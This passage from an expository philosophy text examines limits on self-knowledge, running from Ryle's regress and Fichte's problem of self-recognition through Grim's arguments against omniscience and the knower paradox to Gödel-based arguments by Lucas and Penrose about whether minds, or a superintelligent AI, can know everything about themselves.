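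Ryle's main example is a singing teacher who criticises a pupil by mimicking every word the pupil sings. The teacher then tries to mimic his own singing in the same way, including the mimicry. He never gets past the first word of the song, and however fast he goes, there is always one noise he hasn't yet mimicked. But he can always mimic that noise next, so no noise has to stay unmimicked.

Self-observation is like book reviewing. Someone can review a book, someone else can review that review, and so on without end. Any review can be reviewed later, but at every moment at least one review has not yet been reviewed. The "I" seems mysteriously elusive when we confuse these two facts and conclude that some particular act of self-observation can never itself be observed. Ryle uses the difference to explain why people feel that they could in principle describe last year's self completely, but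 never today's.

A person's series has to stop somewhere. Ryle observes that if we always recalled what we had just been doing, a few seconds after hearing a knock at the door we would be recalling that we had been recalling that we had heard it, with no attention left for anything else. He thinks we instead keep a rough log, which lets us answer if someone asks what we were just doing. People also can't review their own last thought, although others may find out about it.

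A record of a system's state doesn't have to come after that state. When the two-bit observer from Breuer's theorem copied the computer's third bit, its own two bits described the whole computer's state at that moment. The argument from time assumes that every record is a later act of review, in which case no system can have a complete record of its present state. The argument applies to people because their reflections are further events in the life they are reflecting on.

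### The regress of recognising oneself

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant, found a different problem. He criticized the assumption, shared by many philosophers, that people become aware of themselves by turning their attention back on themselves. In *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, Sa Pereira traces this assumption from William of Ockham through Descartes, Locke and Leibniz to Kant. Dieter Henrich revived Fichte's criticism in 1966, and *Commemorating Dieter Henrich* (Dews, 2025) divides it into two objections.

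If the thing that turns its attention back on itself is not yet an "I", it can't be the same thing as the "I" that it finds. If it is already an "I", turning back didn't create it. The other objection is that I can't recognise anything as myself unless I am already familiar with myself. Dews gives the example of glancing at a security monitor in a shop. I know that the person on the screen is me because I recognise the hairstyle or clothes as mine, but for that I must already know that I have that hairstyle or those clothes.

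We can set this out as a regress:

1. Suppose that people are aware of themselves only by recognising something as themselves.
2. To recognise something as myself, I must see that it has a feature that I know to be mine.
3. To know that a feature is mine, I must already be aware of myself.
4. By step 1, that earlier awareness required an earlier recognition, which required a still earlier awareness, and so on.

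This regress is vicious because each recognition depends on the one before it, so nobody could make the first. Similarly, a cartographer who had to finish every inner map before starting the one around it could never begin.

Fichte tried to solve this problem in several ways. He first wrote that the "I" posits itself, meaning that it comes into being all at once through its own activity. Henrich objected that an activity can create itself without knowing that it does. Fichte then wrote that the "I" posits itself *as* positing itself, which adds the knowledge but doesn't explain how it is connected to the activity. Later he called the "I" an activity with an eye implanted in it, which is only a metaphor. Henrich's own attempts also failed, and during the 1970s he concluded that every explanation of self-consciousness is circular and that we have to accept it as a basic fact. *From Being Reflexive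 to Absolute Reflection* (Schick, 2021) defends Fichte against Henrich by reading Fichte's "I" as a modified version of the theory of reflection.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker showed in 1968 how to reject step 1. *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* traces the idea to an example of Wittgenstein's. After an accident, I might feel a pain in my arm, see my neighbour's broken arm beside me and think it is mine. But if I say that I have toothache, I haven't recognised anybody, so I can't have noticed a toothache and mistaken its owner for myself, though I may be wrong in other ways. Shoemaker called such statements immune to error through misidentification.

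A car's fuel gauge is similar. It can show the wrong level, but the driver doesn't have to work out which car's tank it is measuring, because it is connected only to this one's. A security camera, by contrast, can show anyone. According to *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, Gareth Evans explained this immunity to misidentification by how people get the information, and argued, against Shoemaker, that it also covers some statements about the body. For example, I can know that my legs are crossed without looking at them and recognising them as mine.

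If some self-awareness does not require recognizing something as oneself, the regress never starts. Hume's failure to find a self among his perceptions also matters less, because even if he had found one, he would have needed some way to tell that it was his.

Ernst Tugendhat used a related point about language against Henrich. When I say "I am annoyed", the word "I" doesn't identify anyone. It refers to a person whom others can identify from outside. Henrich replied, according to Dews, that speakers must also know that they have this knowledge, because their listeners credit them with it. They must then be aware of imagining how their listeners see them, and aware of that awareness, which starts another regress. But the regress follows only if speakers must take every step each time. If they only need to be able to take the next step when asked, as with Ryle's log, they can stop after one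 or two.

The regress refutes only theories on which all self-awareness depends on recognition, so it doesn't support Henrich's broader conclusion that self-consciousness has no explanation. The comparison with a fuel gauge doesn't explain consciousness, since a gauge isn't aware of anything, but it does show how a system can get information about itself without first identifying itself.

### Awareness of awareness

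A similar regress threatens theories of consciousness. Ryle attacked the view that minds are automatically aware of everything that happens in them. If I am conscious of making an inference, then on this view I must also be conscious of being conscious of it, and so on, which would wrap every thought in infinitely many "onion-skins" of consciousness. The regress needs three assumptions:

- Every mental state is conscious.
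- A mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it.
- That awareness is a further mental state.

In *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (1986) proposes that a pain is conscious if the person also has a thought, at about the same time, that they are in pain. This thought must not seem to come from inference or observation. It doesn't have to be conscious itself, and would become so only if the person had a further thought about it, which is unusual. The regress therefore normally stops after two states, the pain and the thought about it.

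Others give up the third assumption and hold that the awareness is part of the conscious state itself. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, doubts that this makes much difference, because the single state would still have two distinct parts. Peter Carruthers proposes instead that a state is conscious if the person is merely disposed to have a thought about it. Rosenthal replies that it isn't obvious how a disposition could make anyone aware of anything.

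Critics of Rosenthal's theory object that if the pain and the thought about it are separate, the thought could be wrong, and could even occur without any pain. Rosenthal accepts this and argues that such errors do happen. In experiments on change blindness, people look at an object that changes and are aware of seeing it as it was before, although their visual system has registered the change.

Rosenthal's answer to the regress implies that a person always has at least one mental state they are not aware of, namely the highest thought in the series. A further thought could make whichever thought is highest conscious. But if every item of knowledge about oneself had to be a separate conscious thought, complete self-knowledge would require infinitely many of them.

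### Why this is not a diagonal argument

Ryle's reviews seem to fit the table from the general diagonal argument. In this table, each review comments on all the earlier ones:

| | About review 1 | About review 2 | About review 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review 1 | **no** | no | no |
| Review 2 | yes | **no** | no |
| Review 3 | yes | yes | **no** |

Reversing the diagonal gives yes, yes, yes, which matches none of the three reviews, so none of them comments on all three. But we can reach this conclusion without reversing the diagonal. Ryle assumes that no review comments on itself, so no review can comment on every review, however many there are. Cantor's argument assumes nothing about the entries on the diagonal.

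We can see the difference by dropping Ryle's assumption. Suppose a fourth review reads, "All four of these reviews, including this one, are too long." Every review now has a comment. The diagonal argument still gives a missing row, because the diagonal is now no, no, no, yes, and reversing it gives yes, yes, yes, no. That row would belong to a review of exactly those reviews that don't review themselves, which is impossible for the same reason as the village barber. But an editor who wants every review to receive a comment doesn't need such a review.

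Ryle comes closest to a diagonal argument when he discusses predicting oneself. When I predict what I will do, I can't include my act of predicting among the facts I base the prediction on. Since that act may affect what I do, I always overlook at least one relevant fact. Ryle compares this to a swimmer trying to overtake the waves he sends ahead of himself, and concludes that when I try hard to foresee what I will do, I will probably be wrong.

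This falls short of a diagonal argument for the same reason the example of Peter's brain scan does. Ryle says only that predicting *may* change what I do, not that I am certain to defy my own prediction. Overlooking a fact therefore makes the prediction less reliable, but it can still be correct.

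## Whether anything could know every truth, including those about itself

Ryle's limits on self-observation arise because people think one thought after another and soon run out of attention. Believers in an all-knowing God have usually supposed that God has no such limits and knows every truth at once, including every truth about God. In the 1980s the American philosopher Patrick Grim argued that no being could know every truth, because there are too many of them.

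### Grim's argument

Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, published the letters in which they debated this argument. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, defended omniscience. Grim's argument runs as follows:

1. If some being knew every truth, there would be a set T of all truths.
2. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members.
3. For each subset of T there is a separate truth about that subset, such as whether a particular truth belongs to it.
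4. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some out.
5. So there is no set of all truths, and no being knows every truth.

Suppose T contained only three truths, one of them "snow is white". T would have eight subsets, counting the empty one and T itself. For each subset, there is a truth about whether "snow is white" belongs to it, which makes eight truths. We could add them to T, but the larger set would have even more subsets. The same happens if T is infinite.

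The argument also works for complete self-knowledge, which covers only truths about the knower. Suppose a set contains all the truths about Tally, our forty-instruction program. For each subset, Tally either knows everything in it or doesn't, and either way, that fact is a truth about Tally. So no set can contain all the truths about Tally.

### Whether knowing everything requires a set of everything

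Plantinga agrees that there is no set of all truths, but denies that omniscience requires one. On his definition, an omniscient being knows every true proposition and believes no false ones, where a proposition is what a sentence expresses. We can talk about every proposition without collecting them into a set, as we do when we say that every proposition is either true or not true.

Grim objected that logicians explain "every" by means of sets. On the standard account, "everything is F" is true if every member of a certain set is F. Plantinga replied that this account already uses the word "every", so it can't be what gives the word its meaning. He also thought it gets the meaning wrong, because it treats "all dogs are good-natured" as a statement about each dog that actually exists. If there had been a few extra, bad-tempered dogs, that sentence would have been false even if every actual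 dog had stayed good-natured.

Grim then restated the argument without sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and we pair each truth with a different property of truths. Let D be the property of being a truth that lacks the property it is paired with. No truth can be paired with D, because that truth would have D exactly if it lacked D. Every such pairing therefore leaves out a property, so there are more of these properties than truths. But for each property there is a separate truth, namely that it is a property, so there are at least as many truths as properties, which is a contradiction.

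Plantinga answered that D may not exist. If we run the same argument about properties and make each property its own partner, D becomes the property of not applying to itself, which leads to Russell's paradox. Grim replied that if D isn't a property, it is at least a condition, and there is a separate truth for each condition too, so the argument starts again. He also asked for a rule for deciding which properties like D to reject. Plantinga's rule was to give up whichever of the conflicting statements is least plausible, and he was much surer that every proposition is true or not true than that D exists.

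Set theory offers Plantinga only a partial precedent. It avoids Russell's paradox by restricting which conditions define a set, but that restriction also means there is no set of all sets. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, defends omniscience differently, by arguing that "truth" and "proposition" are not proper sortal terms. Such terms, like "dog", settle what counts as one thing of a kind. On this view, the lack of a set of all truths doesn't show that nobody could be omniscient.

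### Whether the argument defeats itself

Grim's argument without sets seems to show that no proposition is about all propositions. But that conclusion is about all propositions, and so is at least one of the premises needed to reach it. Plantinga concluded that no argument of this kind can be sound, because if it were, one of its premises wouldn't exist.

Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and agreed that he couldn't state his conclusion in general form. But he thought that whenever someone proposed a particular being as omniscient, he could still use premises that person accepted to find a truth the being had missed. Plantinga replied that even these premises mention pairings with all propositions, so they presuppose what Grim doubts. Lembke (2012) sides with Plantinga and considers Grim's argument self-referentially incoherent.

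Plantinga's objection to the general conclusion is good, but it doesn't identify which of the plausible premises is false. It also doesn't affect the original argument about sets, which both philosophers accept. That argument implies that no library, database or memory can hold every truth as a separate item, because its contents would form a set. An omniscient being would have to know truths in some other way.

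Grim's argument also covers truths that nobody could put into words. We can list all the sentences of a language in order of length, so there are only as many sentences as whole numbers. An infinite set of true sentences has far more subsets than there are whole numbers, so most of those subsets have no sentence about them. If complete self-knowledge only has to cover questions someone could type, the relevant truths form a set and Cantor's theorem is no obstacle, though another argument needs only one sentence.

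### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. It concerns the sentence "This sentence is known to be false." Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, turns it against omniscience. Let S be the sentence "God knows that this sentence is false", and let not-S be its negation. S is true exactly if God knows not-S. Three assumptions then lead to a contradiction:

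1. Whatever God knows is true.
2. God knows assumption 1.
3. God knows everything that follows from what God knows.

Suppose S is true. Then God knows not-S, so by assumption 1, not-S is true and S is false. Since S can't be true without being false, it is false. We have now derived not-S from assumption 1. By assumption 2, God knows assumption 1, so by assumption 3, God also knows not-S. That makes S true, so S is both true and false.

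The same derivation works for any knower, but assumption 3 is plainly false for people, since nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. An omniscient being would have no such gaps. Even dropping assumption 3 may not avoid the paradox. PhilArchive's *Results for 'Knower paradox'* includes a variant by C. B. Cross that doesn't need it, because it replaces "known" with "derivable from something known", which automatically covers whatever follows from what is known.

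One could also reply that God knows propositions, not sentences, and that S may be a meaningless string of words that expresses no proposition. Grim answers with a new sentence, "The negation of this sentence expresses a proposition that God knows." The three assumptions are just as plausible for "expresses a proposition that God knows", so the contradiction returns.

The usual way to avoid the paradox is to treat "God knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of as a predicate, which describes a sentence by name. We can then no longer form S, because S has to describe itself. But to state that God knows all truths, we have to generalise over everything God might know. Grim argues that if a language can generalise in this way and can also name its own sentences, we can define a predicate that brings the paradox back. *Operators in the paradox of the knower*,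 published in 1993, also argues that operators alone don't avoid the paradox.

We could also divide knowledge into levels. Level-one knowledge would cover only sentences that don't mention knowledge, level-two knowledge would also cover sentences about level-one knowledge, and so on. No level then contains a sentence about its own knowledge, so we can't build S. But "God knows all truths" doesn't belong to any level either. If we allow the phrase "God knows at some level", we can use it to build S again.

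Finally, we could keep all three assumptions and weaken the logic. Without the rule that every sentence is either true or not true, the fact that S implies not-S no longer proves not-S. Logicians have built consistent theories this way. This option would be hard for Plantinga to accept, because that rule was his main example of an obvious truth about all propositions.

### A sentence that Tally can't know

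For a program, we don't need all three assumptions. We stipulated earlier that Tally knows a statement if it is true and Tally reliably answers yes to it. By this standard, a program that answers yes to everything knows every truth, so we should add Plantinga's condition that an all-knowing being accepts no falsehoods.

Suppose all the sentences a user could type are numbered, and sentence 57 is "Tally does not reliably answer yes to sentence 57." If Tally reliably answers yes to it, Tally accepts a falsehood. If not, the sentence is true and Tally doesn't know it. Tally therefore can't know every truth about itself without also accepting a falsehood. The programmer can know whether sentence 57 is true by watching what Tally does.

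Treating knowledge as an operator or dividing it into levels doesn't help here, because whether a program answers yes to a typed sentence is an ordinary fact about its behaviour. But Tally might accept the same fact in different words, answering yes to "Sentence 57 does not reliably get a yes from Tally" and no to sentence 57 itself, as long as it doesn't have to accept everything that follows from what it accepts. We can prevent this with another sentence: "Tally does not reliably answer yes to any sentence that means the same as this one." If Tally reliably accepted this in any wording, it would be wrong.

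### Knowing that you don't know everything

Most formal logics of knowledge treat "knows" as an operator and contain no sentence like S. In these logics, an agent can know every truth the language can express by ruling out every possibility except the actual one.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, works out which statements an agent can't know in epistemic logic. In the standard version, called S5, whatever agents know is true, and they always know what they do and don't know. Yamada proves that every unknowable statement in S5 is equivalent to one of the form "this is true, but I don't know it". For example, you can't know "it is raining, but I don't know that it is", because you would have to know that it is raining, which would make the statement false. Someone else could know this about you. But such statements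 are true only of agents who are ignorant of something, so they don't show that omniscience is impossible.

You can, however, know that you are missing some truth. Suppose you know that your keys are either in the drawer or in your coat, but not which. Then you know that either "they are in the drawer, but I don't know it" or "they are in my coat, but I don't know it" is true. Yamada shows that an agent can know an either-or statement of this kind, even though it can't know either part.

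Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, seems to prove the opposite, that a rational agent can't know whether she knows everything. The model starts with a set Ω of all the states the world could be in. An event is a set of states, so the event that it is raining contains every state in which it rains. For each event E, KE is the event that the agent knows E, and ¬KE is the event that she doesn't. Rathke makes two assumptions:

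- *Truth*: KE is part of E, so the agent knows only what is the case.
- *Monotonicity*: if E is part of F, then KE is part of KF, so an agent who knows that it is raining heavily also knows that it is raining.

Ω contains every state, so it happens whatever the world is like. Rathke reads ¬KΩ as the event that the agent doesn't know everything, and proves that she can never know that this event has happened. By Truth, K¬KΩ, the event that she knows ¬KΩ, is part of ¬KΩ. Since ¬KΩ is part of Ω, K¬KΩ is also part of KΩ by Monotonicity. No state belongs to both KΩ and ¬KΩ, so K¬KΩ is empty. According to Rathke, learning more doesn't change this, because the agent may come to know that she was missing something before, but not that she still is.

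The proof is correct, but it concerns only an extreme kind of ignorance. By Monotonicity, an agent who knows any event also knows Ω, so in the states in ¬KΩ the agent knows nothing, not even that it is either raining or not raining. The theorem therefore shows only that nobody can know that they know nothing. People can still know that they don't know everything, as someone looking for their keys does.

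Most models of knowledge assume that the agent always knows Ω. The event ¬KΩ is then empty, and the theorem rules out nothing of interest. Rathke rejects this assumption on the grounds that the agent would then lack no knowledge from the start, but the person looking for the keys always knows Ω and still doesn't know where they are. An agent who always knows Ω also knows that she knows it, since KΩ is the same event as Ω. The theorem therefore doesn't support Rathke's claim that she can't know "if she knows everything or not".

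### Beliefs about each other's beliefs

Complete self-knowledge would also include knowing what others believe about you. Game theorists study such beliefs because a player's best move can depend on what an opponent expects. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a combination of beliefs that two players can't have: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." Bob's assumption is his strongest belief about Ann, which implies all his other beliefs about her.

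If Ann does believe Bob's assumption is wrong, then his assumption is right in her view, because she thinks he assumes that she believes this. So she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then she thinks Bob is mistaken about what she believes, so she does believe his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

The formal proof uses only the players' beliefs about each other, so neither has to examine their own mind. Abramsky and Zvesper reduce it to Lawvere's diagonal argument and extend it to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Carl believes that Bob assumes something. Yamada notes that Ann can't hold the belief even if she doesn't know what she believes. By contrast, "it is raining, but I don't believe it" is impossible to believe only for agents who know what they believe. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) gives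 a version without self-reference, modelled on Yablo's paradox. Yablo's paradox is an infinite series of sentences, each stating that all later ones are untrue.

This is why any catalogue of the players' possible beliefs has gaps if the players can use first-order logic. The gaps disappear if the players only have to be able to believe each possibility, rather than assume it, which means holding it as their strongest belief. They also disappear if only Ann has to be able to assume every possibility about Bob, and Bob doesn't have to do the same about Ann. Wolpert's theorem about two devices has a similar exception. Even when the catalogue has gaps, Ann can still be right about what Bob actually believes.

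### What a superintelligent AI could know about itself

Even a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at almost all intellectual work, could not know every truth about itself. For any AI that answers typed questions, we can write a counterpart of sentence 57, and the AI will either accept a falsehood or miss a truth. A more powerful version might know the truth that the old one missed, but it would have its own counterpart.

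The AI could follow this argument and so know that it isn't all-knowing. But if it accepts everything that follows from what it accepts, it can't know that it accepts no falsehoods. If it knew that, it would infer that it doesn't accept its own sentence 57, conclude that the sentence is true, and so accept it, which would make the sentence false.

An AI could also not know some truths about itself for ordinary reasons. If its computer isn't connected to a network, it may have no way to find out how many other copies of it are running or what people think of it, however well it reasons.

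None of these arguments limits how much more an AI could know about itself than a person knows about themselves. Nobody can list the connections in their own brain, but an AI could have its whole program available as data, keep a record of every step it takes, and rerun an old calculation with a different input to see what it would have done. A short program built by Kleene's method can answer correctly, for every whole number *n*, whether its own text is longer than *n* characters. Its answers include infinitely many truths about itself, but not its counterpart of sentence 57.

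Neither a person nor a superintelligent AI would know every truth about themselves, but one could still know far more than the other. The truths missing in these proofs are rarely ones that anybody needs. Sentence 57 doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether an AI would ever delete a user's files. The engineer has to find out whether the AI can answer that question.

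## Whether people escape the limits that bind machines

Someone who watches Tally can know whether sentence 57 is true, even though Tally can't. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used a similar contrast to argue that the human mind is not a machine. His argument relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which limit what a formal system can prove.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

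Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms cover addition and multiplication and allow proof by induction. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". G refers to itself through its code number, much as a quine uses its stored text.

Suppose PA proved G. PA can check any finished proof step by step, so it would also prove "PA proves G". But G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G", so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. If PA is also sound, it doesn't refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser later found another sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, assuming only that PA is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic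 has a statement in its language that it neither proves nor refutes.

The second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the proof mainly repeats the reasoning about G inside the system. PA can therefore prove "if PA is consistent, then G". If it could also prove "PA is consistent", it could prove G, which a consistent PA can't do.

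The reasoning works inside PA because PA meets three conditions:

- If PA proves a statement, it also proves that it proves that statement.
- PA proves that if it can prove A and "if A, then B", it can prove B.
- PA proves that whenever it can prove a statement, it can prove that it can.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked the whole argument with the proof checker Lean. Their version covers any consistent system that includes a small part of PA and whose axioms a program can recognise.

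They also checked Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, which concerns whether a system can prove, one statement at a time, that what it proves is true. For any statement S, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S.

To see why, suppose we add "S is false" to PA as an axiom. If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", the enlarged system can prove that PA doesn't prove S. But the enlarged system is inconsistent only if PA proves S, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must be inconsistent, which means PA proves S. Therefore, PA can't prove that a proof of S would be correct unless it can also prove S.

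### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by a finite list of rules, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce.
3. I can see that this sentence is true.
4. So I can do something that the machine can't, and I am not that machine.
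5. The same argument works against any machine, so I am not a machine.

Lucas compares his argument to a game against a mechanist, someone who believes that the mind is a machine. The mechanist proposes a machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas responds with that machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add the sentence as an axiom, but the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that automatically adds its own Gödel sentences leaves one out.

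Alan Turing had objected that anyone who wins this way beats only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that this is enough, because if the mind is a machine, it must be some particular machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas later described his argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof" of whichever model the mechanist proposes.

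The mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He later summarized it as the claim that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

### What people can see about a Gödel sentence

Hilary Putnam gave the main reply to Lucas in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, in response to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. We can see only that if the machine's system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too, because it is the same conditional that PA proves in Gödel's second theorem. To conclude that the sentence is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and Lucas concedes that there is "no absolute proof" of this.

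People have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the possibility of conscious computers, presents the argument as relying on people's ability to intuit the consistency of many formal systems. But machines can also prove that many systems are consistent. A machine using second-order arithmetic, a stronger system than PA, can prove that PA is consistent. Lucas has to recognise the consistency of any consistent machine the mechanist might propose.

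Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how difficult it can be to know that a system is consistent. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent if the hypothesis is true and inconsistent if it is false, because PA could then refute it. Nobody could know that this system was consistent without settling the hypothesis, which was open when Koellner wrote.

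Someone who could recognise every consistent system could also identify every program that never stops, which no machine can do. If Lucas assumes that people have this ability, he is already assuming his conclusion that people can do something no machine can.

Lucas could instead argue that a machine equivalent to us must be "consistent, provided we are", but his argument would then require us to know that we are consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, since people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

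People also have versions of the Gödel sentence. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence that amounts to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them a different kind of thing from Lucas.

### Checking consistency one proof at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic (PA) can verify its own consistency. PA is consistent if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. For any particular number, PA can prove that the number doesn't code such a proof. Artemov describes a method that produces this proof for any given number, and PA can prove that the method always works.

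Given a number that codes a proof in PA, the method first finds how complex the proof's formulas are. By Tarski's theorem, PA can't define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. The method then uses the definition for that level to show that every line of the proof is true, so no line is 0 = 1.

This is compatible with Gödel's theorem. PA proves "for every number *n*, PA proves that *n* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", but not "for every number *n*, *n* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1". Getting from the first statement to the second requires the principle that whatever PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem shows that PA can't prove this principle.

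Artemov replies that the unprovable sentence is too strong. PA's axioms are also true of structures with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one, which can't code real proofs. But when we ask whether PA is consistent, we are asking about the ordinary numbers, and for them the sentence is true exactly when there is no proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov also describes a trivial method that PA can prove always works. If a number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, the method checks this directly. If the number does code such a proof, the method uses the contradiction to prove that it doesn't. Artemov excludes this method because it doesn't correspond to a real argument for consistency. So PA's proof that a method works isn't enough to reassure someone who doubts PA.

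These results show that a machine can verify more about its own consistency than people often suppose, and Artemov concludes that they undercut Lucas and Penrose. But Lucas needs only one true sentence that the machine can't prove, and the single sentence "PA is consistent" is still an example. Putnam's reply is more effective because it applies to that sentence too.

### Penrose's revised argument

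In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid having to recognise a machine's consistency by inspecting it:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that I can establish.
2. Whatever I can establish is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
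4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just established that sentence by supposing that I am F. F′ can prove whatever I can establish in this way, so F′ can prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Penrose's own conclusion, "I deduce that I cannot be F after all."

The argument is weakest at step 2, which Penrose has to know rather than merely assume. In the knower paradox, similar assumptions about knowledge lead to a contradiction without any mention of machines. The contradiction in step 6 may therefore come from Penrose's assumptions about his own knowledge rather than from the supposition that he is F.

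Koellner shows in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) that Penrose's argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves. Such notions can lead to paradoxes, and Gödel had hoped that resolving these would give "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Stern finds in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory lets us formalise the argument straightforwardly. He does construct a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

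### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. It concerns an ideal human mathematician, who makes no mistakes and has unlimited time and memory:

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that the ideal mathematician can prove.
2. The ideal mathematician proves only truths, so the machine's system is sound.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a statement that this system neither proves nor refutes.
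4. So the ideal mathematician can't prove or refute that statement either.

It follows that either the ideal mathematician exceeds every machine, or some mathematical questions are unsolvable even for the ideal mathematician, or both. Gödel thought the unsolvable questions would include whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner largely agrees. It can be proved in EAT, a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what the ideal mathematician can prove. These axioms assume that the ideal mathematician knows every truth of logic, although most of those truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but doubts that the debate should be framed in such terms.

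Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine, but didn't think he could prove it. He wrote that if he was wrong, the mind is a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and people mistake this inability for a sign that their minds are inexhaustible.

### A machine that can't know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf developed this possibility in reply to Lucas. Perhaps I am a machine but can't know which one. This may seem surprising, because a program can have its own text as data. Suppose that an ideal mathematician is a machine and has its full program on the desk. The problem arises when the mathematician tries to know two things about it:

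1. The mathematician knows that this program produces exactly what the mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician also knows that whatever the mathematician can prove is true.
3. It follows that the program produces only truths and is consistent, so the mathematician can prove that it is consistent.
4. The program must then produce the statement that it is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent program of this kind can't do that.

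The mathematician can read the program but can't know both that it is the right one and that it is sound. The logician William Reinhardt distinguished three claims about the ideal mathematician, which Koellner compares with the assumptions of EAT:

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
| --- | --- |
| Some machine produces exactly what the mathematician can prove | Yes, as Reinhardt proved |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does | Yes, as Carlson proved |
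| The mathematician knows of a particular machine that it does | No, as Reinhardt proved |

Reinhardt conjectured the result in the middle row, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. The mathematician can know "I am one of these machines" without knowing which. Koellner concludes that no argument based on EAT alone can show that the mind isn't a machine. Since EAT seems to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assume, their arguments fail. Penrose's phrase "knowably sound" allows for an algorithm that is sound but that nobody can know to be sound.

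In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) proves a weaker version of Carlson's result, that a truthful machine whose knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense can learn that it is truthful and remain truthful. This isn't obvious, because learning this adds to what the machine knows, and the claim that it is truthful must hold for the additions too.

Conversely, in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011), Alexander constructs a machine that knows its own code number. Its axioms include arithmetic and the statement "I know exactly what program *e* produces". Kleene's recursion theorem lets us choose *e* so that program *e* produces exactly the consequences of those axioms. Everything the machine knows is true, but it doesn't know this. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) presents the two results as a dichotomy in which a truthful machine can know that it is truthful or know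 which machine it is, but not both.

This trade-off applies to knowledge that includes all its own logical consequences. A person or a machine can still have strong evidence on both points. For example, a logical inductor eventually assigns a high probability to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can calculate.

### Whether a system can derive its own limits

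In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) argues that finite systems can't discover their own limits. Buono claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system fails to derive at least one theorem about its own limits. On this view, an AI that describes its limits must have learned about them from outside, although it could understand such a theorem once someone explained it.

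We can test this with a stronger form of Löb's theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked. Let □S mean "PA proves S". For every statement S, PA itself proves

□(□S → S) → □S.

Now let S be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "□S → S" means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. The formula then means that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Equivalently, if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

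PA thus proves Gödel's second theorem about itself. A program that lists PA's theorems will eventually print this one, even if nobody programmed Gödel's theorem into it. Buono counts a system as generating a statement autonomously if it can derive the statement from its own rules, and by that definition PA generates this theorem autonomously.

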